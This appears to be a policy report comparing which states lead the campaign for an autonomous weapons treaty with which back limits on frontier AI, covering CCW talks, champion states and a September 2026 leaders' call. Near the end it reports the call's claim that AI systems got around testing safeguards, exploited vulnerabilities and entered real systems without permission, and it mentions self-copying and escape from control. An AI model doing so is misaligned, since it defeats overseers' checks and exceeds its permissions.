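# Do the states that champion an autonomous weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI?

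## What the two campaigns ask for

Since 2023, a group of states from several regions, including Austria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Sierra Leone and Brazil, has led a diplomatic campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Over the same period, governments have begun to argue about whether anyone should test or restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or stop companies from building more powerful models. A government that wants human control over weapons might also want it over frontier AI. It might just as plausibly care more about getting the technology than restraining it, particularly if it governs a poor country that has very little of it.

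Some states that champion the weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI, mostly the milder kinds, though this answer is provisional. Leadership on the treaty also seems to be a weak guide to which states lead on limiting frontier AI. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models in September 2026, and this report counts neither country among the treaty's champions.

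### What an autonomous weapon is

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon strikes targets without anyone approving each particular strike. Its software compares sensor data about the surroundings with a stored target profile, and the weapon strikes when the two match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the person who activated the weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in its explainer on the talks.

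Diplomats have drafted a longer definition. The December 2025 version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if its user can employ it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment.

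Supporters want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Under the ICRC's version, states would prohibit those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. For the others, states would limit the types of target, where and for how long a weapon may operate, the situations in which soldiers may use it and the scale of its use. These rules would ban a machine that targets people by their appearance but could still allow a warship's air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles.

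Supporters of a treaty do not agree on all of this. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Richard Moyes (2025) of Article 36, a British campaign group, welcomed the Geneva draft as a basis for talks. But he noted that it did not ban anti-personnel systems and thought this unlikely to change soon. The ban was still missing a year later, when the ICRC (2026) asked states to add it in a working paper for the experts' final session. The ICRC also asked for a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by their nature.

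Neither tier applies to the development of AI as such. A government could sign the treaty and continue buying, building and subsidising general-purpose models.

### From Geneva to the General Assembly

The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework to which its parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. They have adopted five so far, including one on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that any state can block any proposal.

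At the Review Conference in December 2021, Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to a Reuters report carried by FXEmpire. The meeting ended without a deal on regulation. A spokeswoman for Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of campaign groups, said then that she expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to start negotiations elsewhere.

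Austria also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and states outside the CCW can take part. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, described the sequence in a speech to Asian and Pacific governments (Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). Seventy states backed a joint statement in 2022. In 2023 Austria and ten partners introduced the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A follow-up in 2024 set up informal consultations in New York, and the 2025 text pressed the Geneva experts to finish their work. Kmentt argued for the move on the grounds that few countries develop these weapons but all will live with them, since they will be cheap and will spread easily. He also wanted room for subjects that the CCW's focus on the laws of war leaves out,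 such as human rights law and the risk of escalation.

Some supporters of talks in Geneva did not welcome talks at the General Assembly in New York. In May 2025 the United Kingdom helped to lead a joint statement praising the CCW as the best chance of progress, which Moyes read as an attempt to keep the subject out of the Assembly. Four months later, 42 states declared that the Geneva draft was ready for negotiation, but the UK did not join them.

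The resolutions ask for less than one might expect. The UN General Assembly's draft of October 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on CCW parties to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It mentions a binding treaty only in the preamble, which notes that the Secretary-General had called for one. The preamble also refers to the "great promise" of new technologies for human welfare and to closing the digital divide so that developing countries can take part in the discussions. These concerns about development and access also run through UN debates on civilian AI.

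### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023, the CCW parties gave their experts a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Campaigners found it less substantial than the discussion had been but good enough to start from, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Türkiye said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript of the talks.

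By mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed that the Review Conference launch negotiations on a new protocol. Their proposal called for twenty-five days of talks over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. It built on the elements from September and named no particular prohibitions. These details come from *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours the treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

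The conference opened on 16 November and stalled that morning. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Most of the talks that followed took place behind closed doors. A majority of states supported Schialer's timetable, and a dozen backed the faster one. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument at the halfway point.

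Ninety-eight states were not enough for a consensus, and the last two days were spent bargaining over single words. Løvold (2026) followed the changes draft by draft in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

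On 21 November, the parties adopted a mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to recommend its legal form at the end. It could still be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, and that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

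Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States for the obstruction, though his account of the final night details only Russia's objections. The Associated Press, in a report that WFTV carried, said advocacy groups complained largely about Russia, and it described the United States as another leading developer that wants fewer restrictions. The Russian daily Kommersant, in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»*, wrote that Russia, the United States, Israel and a number of other countries had found the demands premature and excessive. Delegates did much of the blocking in closed rooms, and the accounts differ on how much each state did, but they agree that the major military powers were among the opponents.

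The proposals that the treaty's leading supporters made before the bargaining started are better evidence of what they want than the agreed text. A consensus text contains only what the most reluctant party would accept.

### Which states count as champions

Three documents show which states lead the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty. Kmentt names eleven sponsors of the first General Assembly resolution, in 2023. The October 2025 draft had 21 sponsors when the UN issued it, though other states could still join afterwards. The proposal to the 2026 Review Conference had seven. Counting each state once, that makes 22 champion states.

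| Where the state appears | States |
|---|---|
| 2023 group, 2025 sponsors and 2026 proposers | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand |
| 2023 group and 2025 sponsors | Costa Rica, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland |
| 2025 sponsors only | Cuba, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Moldova, San Marino, Tonga, Venezuela |
| 2026 proposers only | Panama |

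The six states in the top row have the strongest claim to be called champions of an autonomous weapons treaty. Austria's claim rests partly on a 2024 conference in Vienna, where its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", Computer Weekly reported.

A state's absence from the 2026 proposal does not show that its support had weakened. Switzerland held the presidency of the conference, which gave it a reason to stay neutral, and Costa Rica and Sierra Leone had both joined a paper on the expert talks that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for 44 states. The positions of the Philippines and Sri Lanka are less clear. Both sponsored the resolutions in New York, but neither joined that paper or the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

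Many more states than these 22 vote for the resolutions but do little else. In October 2026 there were 163 yes votes, at least 141 of them from states on none of the three lists. These states should not all be counted as supporters in the same sense as the 22, because a yes vote requires almost nothing of a government, and the 2026 text called for negotiations on "an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding.

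The distinction also matters statistically. The 163 states that voted yes make up 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Of fifty governments chosen at random, about 42 would have voted yes and about six would be champion states. If every yes vote counted as support for the weapons campaign, a list of fifty governments that support limits on frontier AI would therefore appear to overlap heavily with the campaign even if the two were unrelated. An overlap of well over six champion states would suggest a link, although it would not show that the commitment on weapons had caused the support on frontier AI.

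Norway is hard to classify. It has never been on any of the three lists, but it went well beyond voting when it helped to submit the 2025 paper and called in the General Assembly for a strong negotiating mandate. Peru, whose ambassador drafted the compromise timetable, is similarly hard to classify, as are France, Germany and Finland, which joined the call for negotiations in 2025. Under a looser definition of leadership, Norway could count as a leading state. That would change how the September 2026 call looks, since Norway's leader was one of the two who launched it.

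### Frontier AI and the scale of limits

Reports on the Geneva conference often treated autonomous weapons and frontier AI as one subject. The Associated Press called the outcome the latest failure to set guardrails for AI, at a time when experts were warning of systems that escape human control. Some campaigners also work on both. The Future of Life Institute, whose founder Max Tegmark criticised the Geneva result, is also known for warning about advanced AI in general.

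The two campaigns nonetheless seek to limit quite different things. An autonomous weapon is a device with one function, which a lawyer can describe in a sentence. A frontier model has no single function and may write software, summarise a court judgment and help a chemist plan an experiment. It belongs to the frontier only because few or no other models can do more, so the frontier moves when a better model appears. The few companies that build such models are mostly in the United States and China, so nearly all the champion states would be asking for limits on other countries' firms.

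"Limits" can also mean very different things. A government that wants an annual scientific report and a government that wants to halt development might both say that they support the governance of frontier AI. A scale of five steps, running roughly from the least to the most restrictive, keeps them apart:

1. **Shared science and dialogue.** Governments pool evidence and discuss it, and no company has to change anything. The example is the UN's Scientific Panel on AI.
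2. **Transparency, mandatory testing and incident reporting.** Developers may build what they like but must examine it and disclose what they find. The European Union's AI Act puts duties of this kind on the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents.
3. **An international body with standards, verification and capability thresholds.** Inspectors from outside the country could check a model once it passes a set level of capability. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an authority of this sort for future "superintelligence", on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
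4. **Bans on named uses or behaviours.** Certain things become illegal whoever does them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures and experts launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026; a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval was among the possibilities it raised.
5. **Slowing or halting development.** The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

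The order is rough. A ban on a single behaviour that no company wants to permit anyway may constrain companies less than an inspectorate with real powers, and a state can support the ban while rejecting the inspectorate. The weapons treaty most resembles step 4, because it would forbid certain uses of a technology but leave the technology on the market. It also matters whether a government has to act on its position. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta are members of the European Union, so the duties in step 2 are already law for them, regardless of the positions they take at the UN.

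The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments that other interested groups also attend, and the Assembly chose Geneva for 2026 and New York for 2027. Neither body can issue binding rules. Both cover only non-military AI, so the UN handles autonomous weapons and civilian AI in separate forums, and countries often send different diplomats to each.

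The champion states do not negotiate as a single bloc in the civilian talks. Many of them, including Brazil, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. The G77 has grown from 77 members in 1964 to more than 130, and it usually speaks jointly with China. Mexico left in the 1990s after joining the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In debates on AI, one of the bloc's central demands is capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries obtain computing power, data, skills and AI systems of their own. This demand has no place on the scale of limits because it concerns who gets the technology, not what anyone may do with it. A government can support both capacity-building and strict limits.

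## Why support for a weapons treaty might or might not extend to frontier AI

A government can back both a weapons treaty and limits on frontier AI for unrelated reasons. Suppose Ireland signs a statement on frontier models. Its diplomats may have supported the statement because they had spent years arguing for human control over weapons. Or Ireland may have signed because it already applies the EU's AI Act and gives up very little by asking for similar rules elsewhere. Only the first explanation would count as carry-over, which means support for frontier AI limits that comes from a state's commitment to the weapons treaty.

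Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how standards of behaviour spread between governments, often by following campaigns against particular weapons. Most of this work predates discussion of frontier AI, so applying it there involves some guessing.

### Reasons to expect carry-over

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how new norms, or standards of behaviour, spread among states. In their theory, norms begin with "norm entrepreneurs", people who hold strong views about how states should behave and try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. Once the entrepreneurs have won over enough governments, others join because their peers have. Finnemore and Sikkink put this tipping point at roughly a third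 of the world's states, though they thought it also mattered which states joined. The campaign against landmines gained a good deal when France and Britain, which produced mines, began supporting it in 1997, but little from the support of countries that had never made or used them.

By that count, autonomous weapons are well past the tipping point. The first General Assembly resolution on them won 164 votes in 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). But most of the countries that build the weapons, whose support matters most, still resist a treaty. Frontier AI is at a much earlier stage, and the champion states have little direct influence over the American and Chinese companies that build it. They do have experience of organising, since Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria all hosted conferences on autonomous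 weapons between February 2023 and spring 2024. At the end of the Costa Rican conference, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations. If that experience transfers, the same governments should be among the first to organise for limits on frontier AI.

Campaigners also gain by attaching a new demand to a rule that people already accept. Richard Price, who studied the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, called this grafting. Chemical weapons were easier to condemn because states had long outlawed poison. But someone has to make the connection. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support until they renamed the practice "mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

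Human control is the obvious principle to carry over from the weapons treaty to frontier AI. Supporters of the treaty have spent years on the phrase "meaningful human control", and the September 2026 call includes a request for control of frontier models. But "control" means rather different things in the two debates. For weapons, it means that a person decides when and where to use force, while for frontier models it mostly means that the developer can stop a model from doing things nobody asked for. A diplomat could care a great deal about human control of weapons and see no connection with an AI model that writes software. If support for the treaty does carry over, governments should therefore refer to the treaty, or to principles taken from it, when they explain why they want limits on frontier AI.

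Concern for their reputation might also lead the champions to back limits on frontier AI. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that states follow norms partly for esteem, and that states unsure of their standing should be the most eager to adopt new ones. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, can't gain standing through military power, but it can be known for disarmament. A government that values such a reputation has a reason to join a campaign on frontier AI as well, though it could decide that one campaign is enough, particularly if its foreign ministry is small. Signing takes little effort and can still help maintain a reputation, so hosting a conference or drafting a text would be better evidence of commitment.

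Support might also extend to frontier AI through personal networks. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) examined six disarmament campaigns, from landmines to autonomous weapons, and found that a small group of professionals repeatedly held central positions. They took their contacts with them as they moved between organisations. Something similar happens among diplomats. Austria's ambassador, Alexander Kmentt, was earlier one of the main figures behind the nuclear ban. If he or his colleagues took up frontier AI, they could use the contacts they already have.

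### Reasons to doubt it

Good causes often fail to attract a campaign. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* reports that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of specialists, had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004, but other campaigners had virtually ignored it. Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject in 2012, and by April 2013 a coalition had launched outside Parliament in London.

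In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that whether a weapons campaign starts generally depends less on norm entrepreneurs or states than on a few well-connected organisations, which campaign against some weapons but not comparable ones. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, summarised her later book as showing that norm entrepreneurs have to persuade these organisations to adopt their causes, and that social ties affect whether they succeed. According to E-International Relations' review of the book, the organisations look for features such as an obvious victim, an obvious culprit and a credible solution. They also prefer an issue that differs from their existing ones, but not by too much.

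Frontier AI fits this list poorly. Many of the harms people fear from it have not happened yet, so there are few victims to photograph, and experts disagree about which limits would work. Autonomous weapons also fit poorly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen pointed out that in 2013 the weapons had no identifiable victims and were hard to explain in a slogan, and that some respected figures thought robots might reduce civilian deaths. The campaign went ahead anyway, so a poor fit with the list may delay a campaign without preventing it.

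The study's own explanation is that organisations choose issues that suit the expertise they already have, and launch campaigns when staff and money become available. Disarmament groups know subjects like the laws of war, military data and UN procedure. Much of that knowledge would be little help in arguing about how to test a language model, which gives these groups a reason to stay with weapons. The study also noted in 2019 that the campaign against killer robots still had no willing state sponsor. Four years later, eleven states sponsored a resolution. If few champion states are leading on frontier AI in 2026, the reason could be that it is still early.

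Governments, like the UN, tend to handle autonomous weapons and civilian AI separately. Foreign ministries send arms control specialists to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Civilian AI usually falls to the ministry for the economy, science or digital services, which wants to attract investors and may be unfamiliar with the CCW. So a country can champion the weapons treaty in Geneva and adopt a permissive AI strategy at home without anyone in government noticing a tension. The president's or prime minister's office, or a foreign minister interested in both issues, would have to coordinate the two policies.

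A halt to training in California would not close any laboratories in Freetown or San José, so the usual argument that states lose more from limits on a useful technology than from limits on a weapon only partly applies to most states that champion the weapons treaty. They are more likely to worry about access. Licensing could make models more expensive or delay their release in small markets, and security rules could become a reason to deny some countries advanced chips. A government focused on development might therefore object strongly to export controls but hardly at all to mandatory testing by American companies. It might even welcome a pause that gave it time to catch up.

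### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives diplomats a model for limiting a technology that many countries want. It opened for signature in 1968 and recognises the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other country that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with particular regard to developing countries. The nuclear powers also made a concession, because Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

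Many developing countries came to feel that they had kept their commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but received less than they were promised. The treaty's five nuclear powers still have their weapons. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten controls on what they sold, and some treaty members complained that these controls restricted the access to peaceful nuclear technology promised in Article IV. India never joined the treaty and considers it discriminatory. Brazil, now among the leading champions of an autonomous weapons treaty, did not join until 1998.

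A government with this history in mind will ask what it gets in return for any new limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, India called a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature and said it did not want to widen the "technology gap" between states. That argument is stronger for frontier AI, which could do far more for a growing economy than a drone could. It also applies to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The real IAEA sends inspectors, but it also runs programmes that help poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included inspections but no such help, and a diplomat from the G77 would notice the omission.

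The nuclear bargain would be difficult to copy for AI. A power station needs uranium far less enriched than a bomb does, and inspectors can measure the difference, so states can accept limits on bombs in return for help with nuclear power. But the same frontier model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help someone make a poison. States would need a different trade, such as accepting inspections of models above a certain level of capability in return for computing power and access to tested models.

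Weapons treaties also include bargains, though smaller ones. The landmine treaty gives countries with mined land a right to seek help clearing it, and states in a position to help must do so. So a state that champions an autonomous weapons treaty has not necessarily abandoned its principles if it asks for computing power in exchange for accepting limits on frontier AI. If a developing country backed strict limits in a text that offered it nothing, that would be better evidence that support for the weapons treaty extends to AI, because a policy of putting development first could not explain it.

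### Who led on earlier weapons bans

The three big weapons bans since the 1990s make it possible to check whether states that lead on one issue go on to lead on the next.

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments back within about a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria drafted the text, Belgium and Norway hosted important meetings, and a South African chaired the final negotiations. More than 120 states signed in December 1997. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen name Norway as the state supporter of the later campaign against cluster munitions, as Canada had been for landmines. When states in the CCW failed to agree on a mandate for a cluster munitions treaty in 2006, Norway began talks outside it with states including Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Those talks produced a treaty by May 2008.

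This group split over whether to ban nuclear weapons. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria hosted the next two. But when Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa proposed talks on a ban in 2016, Norway and Canada voted against the proposal, and they did not attend the negotiations in 2017. Both belong to NATO, which relies partly on American nuclear weapons. Norway had also elected a new government in the autumn of 2013. A Costa Rican ambassador, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the talks, and 122 states voted to adopt the treaty.

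In the table, "led" means a state belonged to the core group, proposed the negotiations or chaired them. "Joined" means it signed or ratified the treaty without leading.

| State | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear ban (2017) | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Ireland, Mexico | Led | Led | Led | Champions |
| New Zealand | Joined | Led | Joined | Champion |
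| Costa Rica | Joined | Joined | Led | Champion |
| Belgium | Led | Joined | Stayed out | Champion |
| Brazil | Joined | Stayed out | Led | Champion |
| South Africa | Led | Joined | Led | Supporter |
| Norway | Led | Led | Stayed out | Supporter |
| Canada | Led | Joined | Stayed out | Undeclared in 2024 |

Austria, Ireland and Mexico have led every time, over nearly thirty years and many changes of government, which is decent evidence that a commitment to humanitarian disarmament (restricting weapons because of what they do to people) can carry over from one issue to another. The other states in the table seem to have acted more out of self-interest. Norway, Canada and Belgium supported earlier bans but not the one on nuclear weapons, which protect them. Brazil, which has produced cluster munitions, never joined the treaty against them. Austria, Ireland and Mexico have no nuclear ally to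 offend, so the nuclear ban did not test their commitment in the same way.

In 2019 Canada's prime minister instructed the foreign minister to promote a ban on autonomous weapons, yet a Future of Life Institute guide still listed the country's position on a treaty as undeclared in August 2024. The guide counted Norway as a supporter and cited a promise in its government's platform to help regulate the weapons.

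Finland's position is even harder to explain by carry-over. It left the landmine treaty in January 2026, citing the threat from Russia, and eight months later its leader helped to launch the call for control of frontier AI. Evidently a government can want limits on frontier models while stepping back from humanitarian disarmament. Norway, the other country behind the call, fits the reputation theory better when judged by its record since 1997 than by its absence from the recent sponsor lists.

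These treaties all concern weapons, so support should carry over from one to another fairly easily. The same diplomats could handle each one, using similar arguments about civilian harm. If states that backed a ban on cluster bombs often did not back one on nuclear bombs, support should carry over even less often from an autonomous weapons treaty to limits on frontier AI, which is a commercial product.

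The champions' preferred method may not work for frontier AI either. On landmines and cluster munitions, they went ahead without the largest military powers and relied on stigma to influence the states that stayed out. In *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Alexander Hoppenbrouwers doubted that this would work for autonomous weapons. He warned that a treaty could end up in force only in states without the weapons, and noted that fewer than half of UN members had signed the nuclear ban. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, so champion states might reasonably conclude that their method would achieve little, even if they sympathise with the aim.

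### Campaigners who work on both

Support for the weapons treaty could extend to frontier AI if campaigners carry ideas between governments and want limits on both. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations behind the treaty, does want both. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A year later its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. These demands go well beyond transparency and testing, to the top of the scale of limits.

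That same month the institute cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers there called for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn also gave a keynote speech at Austria's 2024 conference in Vienna. Governments that work with the institute on weapons therefore have ample opportunity to hear its case on frontier AI, but these events don't show whether any of them changed its policy as a result.

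The institute's own history gives reason for caution, since people can evidently see autonomous weapons and the underlying technology as separate problems, and governments can too. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017) describes an open letter in which the founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They carried on building general AI. Musk later signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded a new AI company the same year.

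Stop Killer Robots has a narrower purpose. Human Rights Watch (2025), a co-founder, describes it as a coalition of more than 270 organisations in 70 countries that wants human control over the use of force, less "automated harm" and an end to "digital dehumanization", roughly the reduction of people to data for machines to process. Those last two aims could cover police or border software as well as weapons. They concern what a machine does to people, whether it is crude or advanced, so they do not imply a limit on how capable a model may become. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), the coalition asked governments for negotiations on weapons and made no demand about frontier AI.

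The Red Cross is similar. Its mandate is to protect people in armed conflict, and in its 2026 appeal the ICRC urges states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons before the weapons spread beyond control. It does not ask for limits on general-purpose models. An appeal about weapons was unlikely to include such a demand, so its absence is weak evidence that neither organisation would support one. Still, it suggests that the Future of Life Institute is the main link between the two campaigns, and that most of the coalition behind the weapons treaty is not pressing its government allies on frontier AI.

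If support for a weapons treaty carries over to frontier AI through the organisations that lobby for it, states that work closely with the Future of Life Institute should move towards frontier AI limits sooner than treaty champions whose main contacts are Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross. Even if they do, the reason may be that the institute seeks out governments that already agree with it.

### What each explanation predicts

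Three explanations remain possible. A state's commitment to a weapons treaty may lead it to support limits on frontier AI. Governments may judge each limit by how it affects their access to the technology. A common cause, such as EU membership, may produce support for both without either leading to the other. More than one explanation can be true at once. Austria, for example, could have absorbed European habits of regulation and also be acting on its disarmament tradition.

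Comparisons are most useful between similar countries. If Austria backs limits on frontier AI, its support for the weapons treaty may not be the reason, because EU members that never championed the treaty may back those limits too. A Latin American champion of the treaty that signs up to AI limits when its neighbours do not would be better evidence that support carries over, because EU membership cannot explain its choice. Timing also matters, because a commitment on weapons cannot have caused support for AI limits that came before it.

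Support for a UN resolution that praises safe AI and promises help to poor countries cannot separate the explanations, because nearly every government can accept such a text. Signatures on a leaders' call are more selective, but they depend partly on whom the organisers asked. National policy is usually the hardest to fake, except where the AI Act already determines it for EU members.

| Explanation | Signatures | UN votes | National policy |
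|---|---|---|---|
| **Carry-over** | Champions sign calls for frontier AI limits more often than similar states in their region, and some help to organise them | Champions support limits even in texts that offer no help with access | Governments justify AI limits with arguments from the weapons campaign, and disarmament diplomats help to shape the policy |
| **Development first** | Poorer champions sign texts on capacity-building and avoid, or add conditions to, those that could restrict access | Support for limits rises when the text includes computing power, skills or funding | Strategies put adoption and investment first, with light duties on developers |
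| **Common cause, such as EU membership** | EU states sign at similar rates whether or not they are champions, and few champions elsewhere sign | EU states vote together, and being a champion makes little difference | EU champions and other EU members have much the same rules, while champions outside the EU vary widely |

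## Who signed the September 2026 call on frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries called for control of frontier AI. Three of them, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Moldova, had also sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 draft on autonomous weapons. Austria, another sponsor, joined by the next day. The other 17 sponsors, including Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico and Sierra Leone, were not among the original 20. A random selection of 20 UN members would include about two sponsors on average, so an overlap of three is slightly more than expected but could easily be due to chance.

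### What the leaders asked for

The official version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 300 words before the signatures. The leaders first describe how AI could benefit people's lives, science and the economy. They warn that frontier models also pose serious risks, then make requests of companies, governments and UN members.

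The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. These measures fall under step 2 (transparency, testing and incident reporting) on the scale of limits. The wording is a little odd, because only governments can make testing mandatory for every company. The leaders do not promise to pass such a law.

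Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, which is also step 2. The leaders add that countries in every region should have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This is capacity-building, which the scale does not cover, and a modest version of what the G77 wants. The leaders mention neither computing power nor access to the models, so Sierra Leone's government, for example, would get help evaluating frontier models but would still lack the means to build them.

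The leaders ask UN members to consider founding an international body that could issue standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model passes a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Such a body would be step 3, but a government that signs agrees only to explore the idea, which is hardly more than the dialogue in step 1. Even once founded, the body as the leaders describe it would respond to a dangerous model by convening governments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined.

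The leaders do not ask for bans on particular uses (step 4) or a halt in development (step 5). They also do not call for slower development, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all done so earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found the leaders' call too timid. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law. He thought prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

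Some of the call's language is similar to language used in the weapons talks. The leaders write that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and that its use must comply with international law. The UN General Assembly draft on autonomous weapons also affirms that international law applies, and it stresses the role of humans in the use of force. Both texts also reflect concern for poorer countries. The weapons draft mentions the digital divide, and the leaders want oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

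But the leaders never mention autonomous weapons, the CCW or the proposed treaty. If support had carried over from one campaign to the other, one might expect at least a passing reference. They may have left the subject out for tactical reasons, since Türkiye signed the call and does not want the Geneva talks to lead to a binding instrument. At a follow-up meeting in October, Romania's foreign ministry did list military uses of AI among its concerns, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, but Romania is not one of the treaty's champions.

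### The events behind the call

The leaders write that action is needed because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission.

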